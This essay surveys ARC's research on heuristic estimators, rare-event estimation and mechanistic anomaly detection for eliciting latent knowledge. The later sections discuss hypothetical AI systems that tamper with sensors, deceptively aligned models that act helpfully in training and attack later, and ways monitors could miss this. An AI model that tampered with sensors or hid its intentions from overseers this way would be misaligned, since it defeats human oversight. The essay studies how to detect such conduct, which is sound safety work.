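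The estimate should be revised, because if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but *x* and *x* + 2 both avoid it only when *x* leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16 and the factor for 7 is 35/36. Multiplying the factors for all primes gives about 1.32, which raises the original estimate to about 6,920.

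The true count is 8,169, according to the reference page *Twin Primes*. The corrected estimate is still 15% too low because it uses 1/ln *N*, the density of primes near a million, for every number, and primes are more common among smaller numbers. Adding up 1.32/ln²*x* over the whole range corrects this and gives 8,248, about 1% too high.

The same reasoning implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which is much harder to prove. In 2026, an OpenAI researcher used AI to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, but said in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (Han, 2026) that the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved.

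A heuristic argument can also be completely wrong. The presumption of independence again predicts about *N*/ln²*N* pairs of primes of the form *x* and *x* + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even. Sometimes the missing consideration is harder to find. If sums of two cubes were as likely to be cubes as other numbers of their size, the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ should have about three solutions with *a* and *b* up to a million, and infinitely many in total. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The real reason is that every large solution can be built from smaller ones by a formula, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all.

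### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker reads a statement and a proposed proof, and gives no verdict unless the proof settles the matter. A heuristic estimator reads a quantity *X* and any number of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess, even when it has no arguments to go on. It has to accept several arguments because a later one can overturn an earlier one. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator with six properties:

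1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.
3. Anyone who can prove that *X* is at least 0 can supply an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator reads.
4. Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
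6. If no argument gives a reason to think *X* and *Y* are related, the estimate of *XY* is the product of their estimates.

Simple rules can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. If *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove more, it returns 1/2 for each of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). Exactly one of these products must equal 1 and the rest 0, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

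They did not require every argument to improve the estimate, because even a valid proof can make it worse. If *A*, *B* and *C* are each +1 or −1 and nothing more is known, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 raises the guess to 1. If *B* and *C* both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, which is closer to the original guess of 0 than to 1.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has read suggest that its estimate is too low, it should already have raised it. Writing G(*Y* | π) for the estimate of *Y* given the arguments π, this means

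G(*Y* − G(*Y* | π) | π) = 0.

The paper proposes two stronger properties. The first, iterated estimation, requires an estimator's current estimate, based on only some of the arguments, to equal its prediction of the estimate it will give once it has the rest. The second, error orthogonality, also requires the estimator's errors to be unrelated to its other estimates. Both are appealing, but it can be hard to tell whether an estimator has them. The paper therefore tries a property that is easier to test, accuracy, which requires errors to average to zero over a distribution of quantities. It finds obstacles to accuracy in two estimation problems and leaves open what a satisfactory estimator would look like.

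### Cumulant propagation through a small layer

A computation can contain the same kind of hidden relationship as the primes. For example, a circuit might output 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. For random bits, this happens 1/8 of the time. An estimator that treats the two halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is too low because both halves depend on *x*₂.

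Cumulant propagation tracks such relationships from one layer of a network to the next. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a probability distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance or, for two variables, the covariance, and higher ones measure how three or more variables vary together. The estimator starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate those of the first layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the output.

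In an invented example, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A layer computes *z*₁ = *x*₁ and *z*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, to get *a*₁ and *a*₂. A neuron in the next layer outputs ReLU(*a*₁ − *a*₂). Its average output can be estimated in four steps:

1. *z*₁ and *z*₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is 0.6, because both use *x*₁.
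2. The rules for cumulants cover sums and products but not ReLU. The estimator therefore replaces ReLU with the quadratic that fits it best for inputs like these, 0.399 + 0.5*z* + 0.199(*z*² − 1).
3. With this quadratic, *a*₁ and *a*₂ each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.330, and their covariance is 0.5² × 0.6 + 2 × 0.199² × 0.6² ≈ 0.179.
4. The difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ then has mean 0 and variance 0.330 + 0.330 − 2 × 0.179 = 0.302. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.302 ≈ 0.219.

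The true average is 0.178. Without the covariance, the estimate would have been 0.324, so tracking this one relationship removes most of the error. Much of the remaining error comes from using a bell curve in the last step. About 35% of the time, both neurons are off and their difference is exactly zero, which a bell curve cannot represent. Higher cumulants can describe the shape more closely, but there are many more of them.

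ARC chooses how many cumulants to track by comparing the computation required with that of random sampling. For layers of *n* neurons and enough computation to run the network 1/ε² times, it tracks cumulants up to order *d*, the largest whole number for which *n^d* is less than 1/ε². It also tracks some higher-order cumulants in which the same neuron appears repeatedly. With 1,000 neurons per layer and enough computation for ten million runs, *d* is 2, as in the example.

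In 2022, Christiano and colleagues presented cumulant propagation, but they considered it inadequate. A related estimator for logical circuits often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Events too rare to sample

An obvious use for estimates like these is to measure risks that testing would miss. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines low probability estimation as finding

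Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], for *x* drawn from *D*,

where *D* is a distribution of inputs, *M* is a model, and *C* checks its output and returns 1 if it has the property in question. Testing *n* random inputs works if the probability is larger than about 1/*n*. If it is much smaller, the test will almost always find no cases, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The experiment used small language models, and the rare event was the model outputting a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The paper compares two kinds of method. Importance sampling tests more of the inputs that lead to the token, then corrects for having favored them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare event. Both did better than plain random sampling, but importance sampling did best. This was awkward for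 ARC because activation extrapolation is the method that resembles its theory.

Later work on the problem has also found ways to avoid explaining the network. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It presents a new way of scoring such estimates and a method that splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an event requires nine steps, each happening a tenth of the time once the previous one has happened, its probability is 10⁻⁹, but each step is common enough to measure.

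David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote three critical posts about its plans after leaving. In the third, he objected that the error of the estimate would obscure tiny probabilities. In the example above, an error of 0.04 may be tolerable for an average output, but it would hide the difference between a model that causes a catastrophe once in a thousand runs and one that does so once in a trillion. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, counted this among the objections that concerned him most.

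### The no-coincidence principle

ARC expects better estimators because of the no-coincidence principle. If a computation shows a pattern that would be very unlikely by chance, ARC expects the pattern to have an explanation not much longer than a statement of it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers coined the name, and ARC's researchers think most mathematicians and physicists believe something similar.

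The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave 1. A heuristic argument can explain this. The two remainders should be equally common among prime powers, but the squares of odd primes always leave 1, so the primes themselves would have to leave 3 more often to compensate. Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognized this argument until many decades after Chebyshev. They also sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and had no formal test for a bad one.

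Proofs sometimes confirm that a pattern is absent. The Liouville function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. With no reason to expect a pattern, the best guess is that the sum of its values grows about as slowly as a sum of random coin flips. When ARC used this example in 2026, it noted that the assumption behind it was unproven but connected to the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis does imply that the sum stays about that small, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

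Matolcsi found the principle dubious. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every *n* divisible by four, there is an *n*-by-*n* grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that either the conjecture was false or everyone had overlooked its explanation. Matolcsi thought this was an awkward foundation for work on alignment.

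### Matching random sampling

Until 2025 ARC had no standard for when an estimate was good enough. The matching sampling principle supplied one. Let *M*_θ be a network with parameters θ. Someone who runs it on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs gets an expected squared error of ε² Var(*M*_θ), where Var is the variance of its output. In the first version that ARC gives, every θ has an explanation π, at most about as long as θ, that allows an estimator to meet three conditions:

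1. It takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² Var(*M*_θ).
3. It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives examples. In one, the arguments so far suggest that a network's average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who had sampled those inputs at random would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output only for those 100 inputs. If the network really does output 1 every time, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't assume the pattern holds without being given that explanation.

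This version has a loophole, since π could just state the average. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a context *c*, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them, so it has to convey something useful in general.

ARC uses an example to show how a mechanistic estimator could keep up with sampling. A circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The difference might arise because different gates read the same inputs, in which case π can include that fact. Alternatively, only the first ten bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the figure has no deeper explanation, so π only has to specify that the other 90 bits are irrelevant,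 and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

An explanation can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a probability. In another of ARC's examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and the detector shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. Even those samples might be unnecessary if the estimator also had an explanation of each condition.

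Matching the accuracy of sampling would not answer Matolcsi's objection. With a budget of a million runs, the second condition allows an error of about 10⁻¹² in this example, which is a million times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would meet the condition. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will be much more accurate than sampling when a network has a lot of structure, and that trained networks have a lot of structure. If this hope is wrong, the principle is of little use for preventing rare catastrophes.

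### Results on random and trained networks

ARC's clearest successes are on random problems. One is to estimate the chance that a random point on a sphere lies on the positive side of every one of *k* random planes through the center. ARC starts with a polynomial equal to 1 everywhere, adjusts it for one plane at a time to approximate the region that remains, and calculates the exact average of the final polynomial. The same approach works for some other products of random functions. ARC has used it to estimate how often random values satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent (the determinant formula with its minus signs changed to plus signs) of a random grid of +1s and −1s.

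ARC next applied cumulant propagation to random multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. By 2025 it had shown empirically that the method competes with sampling, and had sketched a proof for very wide networks with a fixed number of layers. By 2026, ARC described the algorithm as more efficient than sampling. This claim is about the average over random weights, so the estimate could still be bad for some particular networks.

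This method has trouble with trained networks. It tracks low-order cumulants because they usually matter most in random networks, but this need not be true once the weights have been chosen for a purpose. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer of weights was trained. The explanation π supplied some of the quantities the estimator needed, but ARC had not worked out how to combine them efficiently in every case.

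ARC also works on AlgZoo, a set of very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. One has 432 parameters and finds the second largest of ten numbers. These networks should be easier to explain than a language model because their tasks and inputs are exactly defined. But when Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, he wrote in a comment under *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. Another commenter replied with an exact account of several of them, but the code was private, so readers could not check the account.

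The results so far fit ARC's theory in cases where π can be empty. Those cases test whether an estimator can work without sampling, but not whether explanations of learned structure exist or how to find them. ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires a non-empty π, and says that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

### Advice learned during training

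Matolcsi's main doubt was about what π should contain. A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains why that fact is true. In 2025 ARC thought it might also have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It would then have needed a reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" as another brute fact, and a way to divide a limited budget for explanation among everything the model does.

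In a 2026 comment, Christiano described a newer scheme that he thought avoided this problem within a purely computational setting. ARC used to imagine a single estimator G(*X* | π), but now imagines a family G_*m*(*X* | π), where *m* is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If *X* comes from a random network, π can be empty, and the estimate improves as *m* grows. If *X* comes from a trained network with a trillion parameters, π should have about a trillion parameters and help with typical questions about that network. A specific question that takes *n* bits to state may need about *n* bits of extra advice.

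In this scheme, π contains what the network has learned, while the estimator handles the endless details that follow no pattern, capturing more of them as *m* increases. Nobody has to decide in advance which behaviors to explain, because π describes the network rather than any particular behavior. For a chess program, ARC would hope to calculate how much losing the queen reduces its chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out *m* games. Facts about the real world, such as what follows "Barack", would still have to be learned from data.

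ARC plans to build up π while the network trains, partly because studying the finished weights may be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could recover its structure from them, but somebody who had watched each change during training might still know it. ARC's best guess is that π should be a kind of compressed description. A short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games, but running it would mean repeating the training. A useful π might therefore also include longer programs that run faster.

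### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining what a neural network does is not much harder than finding the network by training. He calls this one much riskier and gives it less than even odds. ARC would use the explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations and then train models against those predictions.

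He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to make this work for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about the models' behavior that sampling cannot answer. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI taking control by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

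The simplest evidence that ARC's core had changed is that neither bet mentions a reporter, a human simulator or even knowledge. What ARC has been willing to revise is further evidence. It has mostly set aside anomaly detection, the method meant to solve ELK, because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture. Hilton, speaking for himself, wrote in 2025 that the best case for the research was a theory of heuristic arguments developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful for something. He valued anomaly detection and low probability estimation as proofs of concept and as ways to refine ARC's plans, but considered both open to revision. When Matolcsi pressed him, he conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of facts learned from data, but he still saw these applications as the part ARC could revise.

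ARC has been much less willing to give up explanation. Importance sampling performed best in the 2024 comparison, and an organization that only wanted good estimates of rare events could have concentrated on improving it. ARC instead chose a principle against treating tested inputs as representative, which made its problem harder, as its commitment to the worst-case standard had in 2021.

ARC also protects its first bet much as Lakatos described. Christiano and colleagues write that when an estimator fails, they assume they have overlooked some heuristic argument. One of their examples is estimating the total weight of all the routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. They considered drawing connections at random, with heavier ones more likely, and treated drawing exactly one connection out of each point as independent of drawing exactly one into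 each point. When a few connections were very heavy, this method did worse than a naive guess. They still assumed that the failure had a reason, and found that drawing the same connection twice makes both conditions fail together. Correcting for this usually gave much better estimates. Like the search for Neptune, this turned a failure into a discovery, but the same attitude would also let ARC wait forever for an explanation of the Hadamard conjecture.

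The first bet is too general to define an agenda alone, because if many mathematicians and physicists accept something like it, it can't distinguish ARC's work from theirs. The second bet does distinguish ARC's agenda, since it requires a search that can explain a network using an amount of compute comparable to training it. But Christiano treats this bet as a gamble, which is not how Lakatos's Newtonians treated their core. He says ARC is prepared to give up on a method that scales worse than training.

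In 2022 ARC wanted explanations largely for the sake of ELK. By 2025 it could state its main conjecture and measure progress on it without mentioning ELK. Laudan's account fits this shift better, because it allows a research tradition to change its deepest commitments gradually.

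## Whether an explanation of a model can answer the original question

Even if ARC could explain everything the SmartVault's predictor does, the owner would still want to know whether the diamond is in the room. If the explanation can answer that, ARC's later work is a slower way to reach its 2021 goal. Otherwise, ARC has replaced the original problem with a different one. People who disagree about the agenda's core could also disagree about whether that second outcome is a success. Someone who thinks the core was explanation could be satisfied with a precise account of the network, even if it never revealed whether the diamond was in the room.

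### A new defense looks like an anomaly

Anomaly detection was ARC's way of getting from an explanation to the diamond. In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's November 2022 post, Christiano described a serious problem with it. There are three ways a diamond can come to look safe:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Somebody tries, and the AI stops them with a clever defense.
3. Somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

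If the training data contains no attempted robberies, an explanation of that data can leave out both the clever defense and tampering without losing anything, so the algorithm gives both a score of zero. Christiano worried that the method might work too well, making a creative defense look as suspicious as a theft.

A smaller *ε* could fix the earlier false alarm about the thief's broken drill because drills sometimes broke in training, but no value of *ε* helps with a defense that never occurred there. The owner could reject every unfamiliar defense. Christiano thought the AI might still be very capable under that rule, since it could use plans that nobody understands as long as the diamond stayed on camera through the usual mechanism. But the vault couldn't respond to a new kind of thief, and the owner wanted one that could.

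Vaniver argued in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post that important cases typically have no earlier examples to compare against. If people ask an AI for a cure for cancer, they have no examples of the cure working, so they can't check that it works for the normal reason. Christiano answered that the patient may have become healthy for a completely new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. Vaniver had already suggested something similar but doubted that it would extend to designs for things nobody has ever built.

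So the detector should examine the path from the diamond to the camera and ignore how the diamond came to be safe. It can't do this with only one sensor. If nobody attempts a robbery, the diamond stays safe, and the camera therefore shows a good picture, but nothing in that chain indicates which link is the diamond.

### Finding the diamond with two sensors

Christiano's remedy was to add a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond's safety is then a common cause of good readings from the camera and the plate. Earlier events, such as the thief staying at home, are common causes too, so the idea is to look for the latest one, the last point before the causal path splits towards the camera and the plate.

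The test has three steps:

1. Consider the explanations that account for at least 1 − *ε* of the correlation between good camera readings and good plate readings in training.
2. Keep those that also account for the camera reading and the plate reading in the new case, taken separately.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the correlation in the new case. If it leaves the correlation unexplained, treat the plan as suspect.

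| New case | Original test | Two-sensor test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Accept | Accept |
| The AI uses a new defense | Reject | Accept |
| A thief tampers with both sensors | Reject | Reject |

The test accepts the new defense. Nearly all of the correlation in training came from the diamond's safety, so step 1 requires every explanation to include the fact that a safe diamond makes both readings good together. Step 2 requires the explanation to account for the good picture in the new case, which it can do only by including the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe. These two facts also explain why the two readings are good together, so the search in step 3 can't find an explanation that leaves this out.

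The test gives a different result when a thief tampers with the sensors. An explanation can include two separate facts, that the thief faked the picture and that the thief weighed down the plate, but ignore that one thief did both. This omission makes the explanation almost no worse on the training data, where tampering was rare or absent. The explanation then accounts for each reading but not for why they occur together, so the test rejects the plan.

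ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from December 2022, applies this idea to a simpler world. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. In the paper's example, scientists can't see the grid and have only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, the second would fire 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this happen a hundred times as often. They suppose that some object travels between the sensors and want to recognize it.

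In the training data, gliders form by chance. If a machine then starts producing gliders, the original test flags its gliders as anomalies, even though they travel between the sensors like any others. ARC concedes that a detector with this defect would not solve ELK. It hoped that a test based on the latest common cause would accept these gliders, and also a glider that arrives only because some device clears the debris ahead of it. It expected this test to reject two separate gliders that happened to hit the sensors 100 steps apart.

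ARC was not sure any of this would work. A correlation describes many cases, so it is unclear what it means to explain a correlation in one new case. ARC thought cumulant propagation could make sense of this but did not know whether other kinds of explanation could. By the time of the November post, ARC had mostly set aside the two-sensor proposal until it had a better theory of explanation.

The result also depends on the choice of sensors. A fake with the same weight and appearance as the diamond would be a single cause of both readings. If the predictor represents "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate" as one step in its reasoning, that step comes after the diamond itself, and the test could accept the fake. More sensors would help, such as one that measures how the object conducts heat. ARC hoped the world offers enough relationships of this kind to identify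 most things. For example, ARC wanted to identify a strawberry as the usual common cause of a certain shape, color, stem and flavor, and to recognize a real one even if an AI had to fight a military campaign to deliver it.

### Whether the explanation is about diamonds

Ramana Kumar questioned whether an explanation of a predictor's circuits is reliably connected to the presence of the diamond. In training, the circuits behave in their usual way whenever there is a diamond, but later they could behave that way without one. A circuit might behave as if objects persist in all the training cases and do something else in an unfamiliar one. Vikrant Varma suggested that a predictor might represent object persistence in a way alien to humans, which a very intelligent thief could exploit. The explanation would then still apply after the diamond was gone.

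Christiano replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post that he didn't think this was possible. He was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were arbitrarily strange, but he asked what would be happening in the vault, and what circuit could produce both the normal forecasts and this one in the same way. The algorithm only needs some explanation that covers the training cases and doesn't cover the new one. If the predictor was simply wrong about what the cameras would show, people could retrain it.

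The request for a concrete case is reasonable, and neither commenter supplied one. But the meaning of "the same way" depends on what counts as an explanation, which ARC had not defined. Christiano acknowledged that arguments on both sides would stay vague until it did.

### Harmless surprises

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), the second of his three posts, treats the problem of new defenses as unsolved. In its example, a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take a diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place without having left the vault. The training data contained no nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could classify this defense as normal and tampering as anomalous.

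Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a detector that relies only on examples would sometimes raise false alarms. They expected this to happen only in outlandish situations, whereas he expected it whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC often avoided the question by studying an easier case, in which it also has a trusted model that is too slow for everyday use. An anomaly is then any input on which the fast model's answer differs from the trusted model's. Matolcsi doubts that this helps much. His example of a slow, trustworthy model is a chess program that examines every possible continuation. A strong neural network will often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching its activations to the steps of that search. Without such a match, he doesn't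 see how the detector would flag a deliberately bad move by the network.

Christiano doesn't discuss the nanobots in his 2026 comments on Matolcsi's first post. His closest answer to the chess example is in a comment under *Returning to ARC*, where he says he would use an estimator to predict how likely the network is to win. If the estimator has a good explanation of the network, its estimate should be lower in games where the network isn't trying to win. This wouldn't require comparing the network with a slower player. But it works because chess has an exact definition of winning, and ARC has no such definition of a diamond being safe.

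### Half-finished tampering

By the time Matolcsi left, ARC had another proposal for distinguishing tampering from unfamiliar but honest plans. It relies on the fact that tampering tends to look incoherent if the AI does only part of it. Matolcsi considers the two-sensor idea a precursor to this proposal.

Suppose the diamond is about to disappear and the AI's plan fakes the picture on ten cameras, with a separate action for each. Somebody deletes each of these actions with probability 1/2 and uses the predictor to forecast what the cameras will show. There is about a 0.2% chance (2/2¹⁰) that all ten fakes survive or none do. Otherwise, some cameras show a diamond and others show an empty pedestal. If the plan instead protects the diamond without faking any pictures, deleting half of its actions may let the thief succeed, but every camera will then show the theft.

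Matolcsi calls this a clever idea and gives four reasons for doubt:

- Nobody knows how to do it in general, and he never saw why ARC's explanations would be the right tool. Researchers could already disturb a model's inputs or activations at random and look for signs of tampering, and he thinks they should.
- Trying every subset of a plan takes exponential time. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. This worries him least, because an efficient search could probably avoid most of them.
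- The AI might hire people to fake the pictures, or build another AI to do it. If somebody deletes part of the hiring, the whole operation may fail, and the cameras then agree.
- A thief may tamper too. If an honest AI protects both the diamond and the cameras, deleting half of its actions could let the thief take the diamond and fake half of the pictures. The readings would disagree, and the test would reject the honest plan.

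ARC responded to the problem of hired people by proposing to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation might include both that the hired people will tamper with one camera and that they will tamper with another, and leaving out only one of these facts makes the forecast incoherent. Matolcsi doesn't understand how this would work. An honest defense also succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether leaving out that fact would make the cameras disagree. He allows that there may be a sensible version that he never grasped.

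ARC accepted that thieves who tamper with the cameras are a weak spot and had no solution. Christiano's comments on Matolcsi's first post don't mention the proposal. I think the doubt about tampering is the most damaging of the four, because it applies however good the search or the explanation is. A thief who wants to take a diamond unnoticed has an obvious reason to fake the pictures, so an honest AI would often have to defend the cameras.

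### Explanations that rely on goals

In his first post, on finding explanations, Matolcsi describes how people explain what other people do. He expects to find food in a shop in the morning because its employees are fairly competent and their job is to stock the shelves, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food. In a world full of agents, an explanation that never relied on anyone's goals would be impractically long.

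An explanation that relies too much on the AI's goals and competence is useless for ELK. For example, "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so they will show a diamond" is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture, so it can't help us distinguish the two cases. Matolcsi never learned how much of this reliance ARC would allow.

In 2022, Christiano told Kumar that a heuristic argument can't just assert that a predictor works, but has to trace how its activations lead to its forecasts. This requirement doesn't cover agents outside the model. If the AI hires guards, the predictor's reasoning may include the guards' goals, and then an explanation of the predictor will include them too.

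In 2026, Christiano agreed that people would be uncertain whether an AI built by their AI was aligned, and added that their own AI would be uncertain too. ARC promises to give an aligned AI the best techniques available for aligning its successors, but does not promise that it will succeed. This answers the worry when the predictor has no idea how the guards will make the cameras show a diamond. The predictor then doesn't know whether the diamond will be there, so an honest answer would be uncertain. Christiano's reply doesn't cover the case that matters for ELK, in which the predictor knows exactly how the guards will do it but the explanation describes only their goals.

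### A schemer's usual reason

Matolcsi objects in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that a deceptively aligned AI always acts for the same reason, which is to gain power in the long run. During training this leads it to be helpful, and later it leads it to attack. A broad enough description of the AI's normal reason would therefore count the attack as normal, while a narrower one may again cause false alarms about harmless novelties.

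ARC's algorithm favors the narrow description. As with the paperclip-seeking predictor, an explanation of training can treat the decision to be honest as a constant, so it doesn't cover the first lie. Matolcsi replies that the AI may have done small harmful things in training that nobody noticed. How much this matters depends on *ε*. If those acts account for 0.01% of the behavior and *ε* is 0.1%, the explanation can still leave them out. If they account for 1%, *ε* has to be at least ten times as large for the explanation to omit them. That would cause more false alarms, and someone would have to realize that *ε* needs to be larger.

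The newer plan in *Returning to ARC* is to train models against predictions of what they would do in new situations. This doesn't require anyone to decide what the usual reason is, because an AI waiting for a chance to do something bad would do it when the chance came, whether or not its motive had changed. The plan avoids Matolcsi's objection, but it requires a way to recognize a bad result, which in the vault means knowing whether the diamond is there.

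### Facts that the network only learned

Matolcsi was most afraid of facts like "Obama" following "Barack", which a network only learned from data. Here Christiano's reply is the most detailed.

If ARC accepts too many facts without explanation, it may miss deception, and if it accepts too few, it may waste effort. Matolcsi imagines a model that knows both that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but has never connected them. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it found anything related to deception. ARC answered at the time that an explanation only has to contain as much as the model knows, but Matolcsi never understood how to make this precise.

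Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC now wants to learn facts about the data and explain everything the model does with them. This doesn't require a strict line between facts about the data and the workings of the model, because ARC's approach prefers simple facts. For example, the link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, and a tiny part of the network represents it. But the claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, since stating it requires describing the model. A learning system would not adopt that claim as a basic fact about the world when much simpler facts, combined with the model's workings, explain the same behavior.

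ARC would learn whichever facts help predict how well the model does at its task. If an AI uses a calculator, for example, one such fact is that the calculator gives correct results. Christiano thinks this method should capture at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. He admits that ARC has given this part of the plan less attention. If the plan fails, he expects it will probably also fail for networks in exactly defined settings, where there are no such facts to learn.

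This is a good answer to the worry about deception, but it leaves a difficulty for the vault. That a camera usually shows what is in front of it is the sort of simple fact ARC would accept, and the training data may contain no exceptions. An explanation that takes this fact as given can't reveal a fake picture unless it also includes the predictor's knowledge of how cameras fail, and somebody still has to find that knowledge within the explanation. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi reaches the same problem by a different argument, writing that extracting a scheming model's own estimate of when its chance will come is more or less the old problem of ELK.

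### The position in 2026

ARC's Mike Winer lists five ingredients of ARC's plan in a 2026 overview and marks only anomaly detection as optional. He writes that he can't begin to describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues still think it is possible. ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models do well at their training tasks. He thinks anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

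The question about the diamond still has a place in ARC's agenda. Winer's list also includes a function that scores what the AI does, so that there is something to align the AI to. The AI should score well for making the world better by the user's own eventual judgment, not for influencing that judgment. Winer calls telling these apart a real technical problem. It is a more general form of sensor tampering, since a user whom an AI has misled into approving is in the same position as an owner watching a fake picture. He also considers this the most neglected part of the agenda and doesn't expect ARC to be able to test solutions for years.

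In an exchange under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes what people could learn from ARC's methods without solving that problem. He says the system would never report that a model is "trying" to take over, because that word would not appear in any of its outputs. People would instead ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when the model starts a takeover.

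The SmartVault's owner could use the same approach and ask how likely a guard is to find an empty pedestal after walking in and checking. This question is about an observation, so the estimator doesn't need a concept of a diamond. The answer would be enough to expose a thief who faked the camera picture and left the pedestal empty. The approach would fail if the thief also left a perfect fake diamond or bribed the guard, a problem Christiano raises himself. People could ask about a more thorough investigation, such as shutting down all AI at the most revealing moment. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would be a huge advance and would require solving the core difficulties of alignment, but would still be far from bulletproof.

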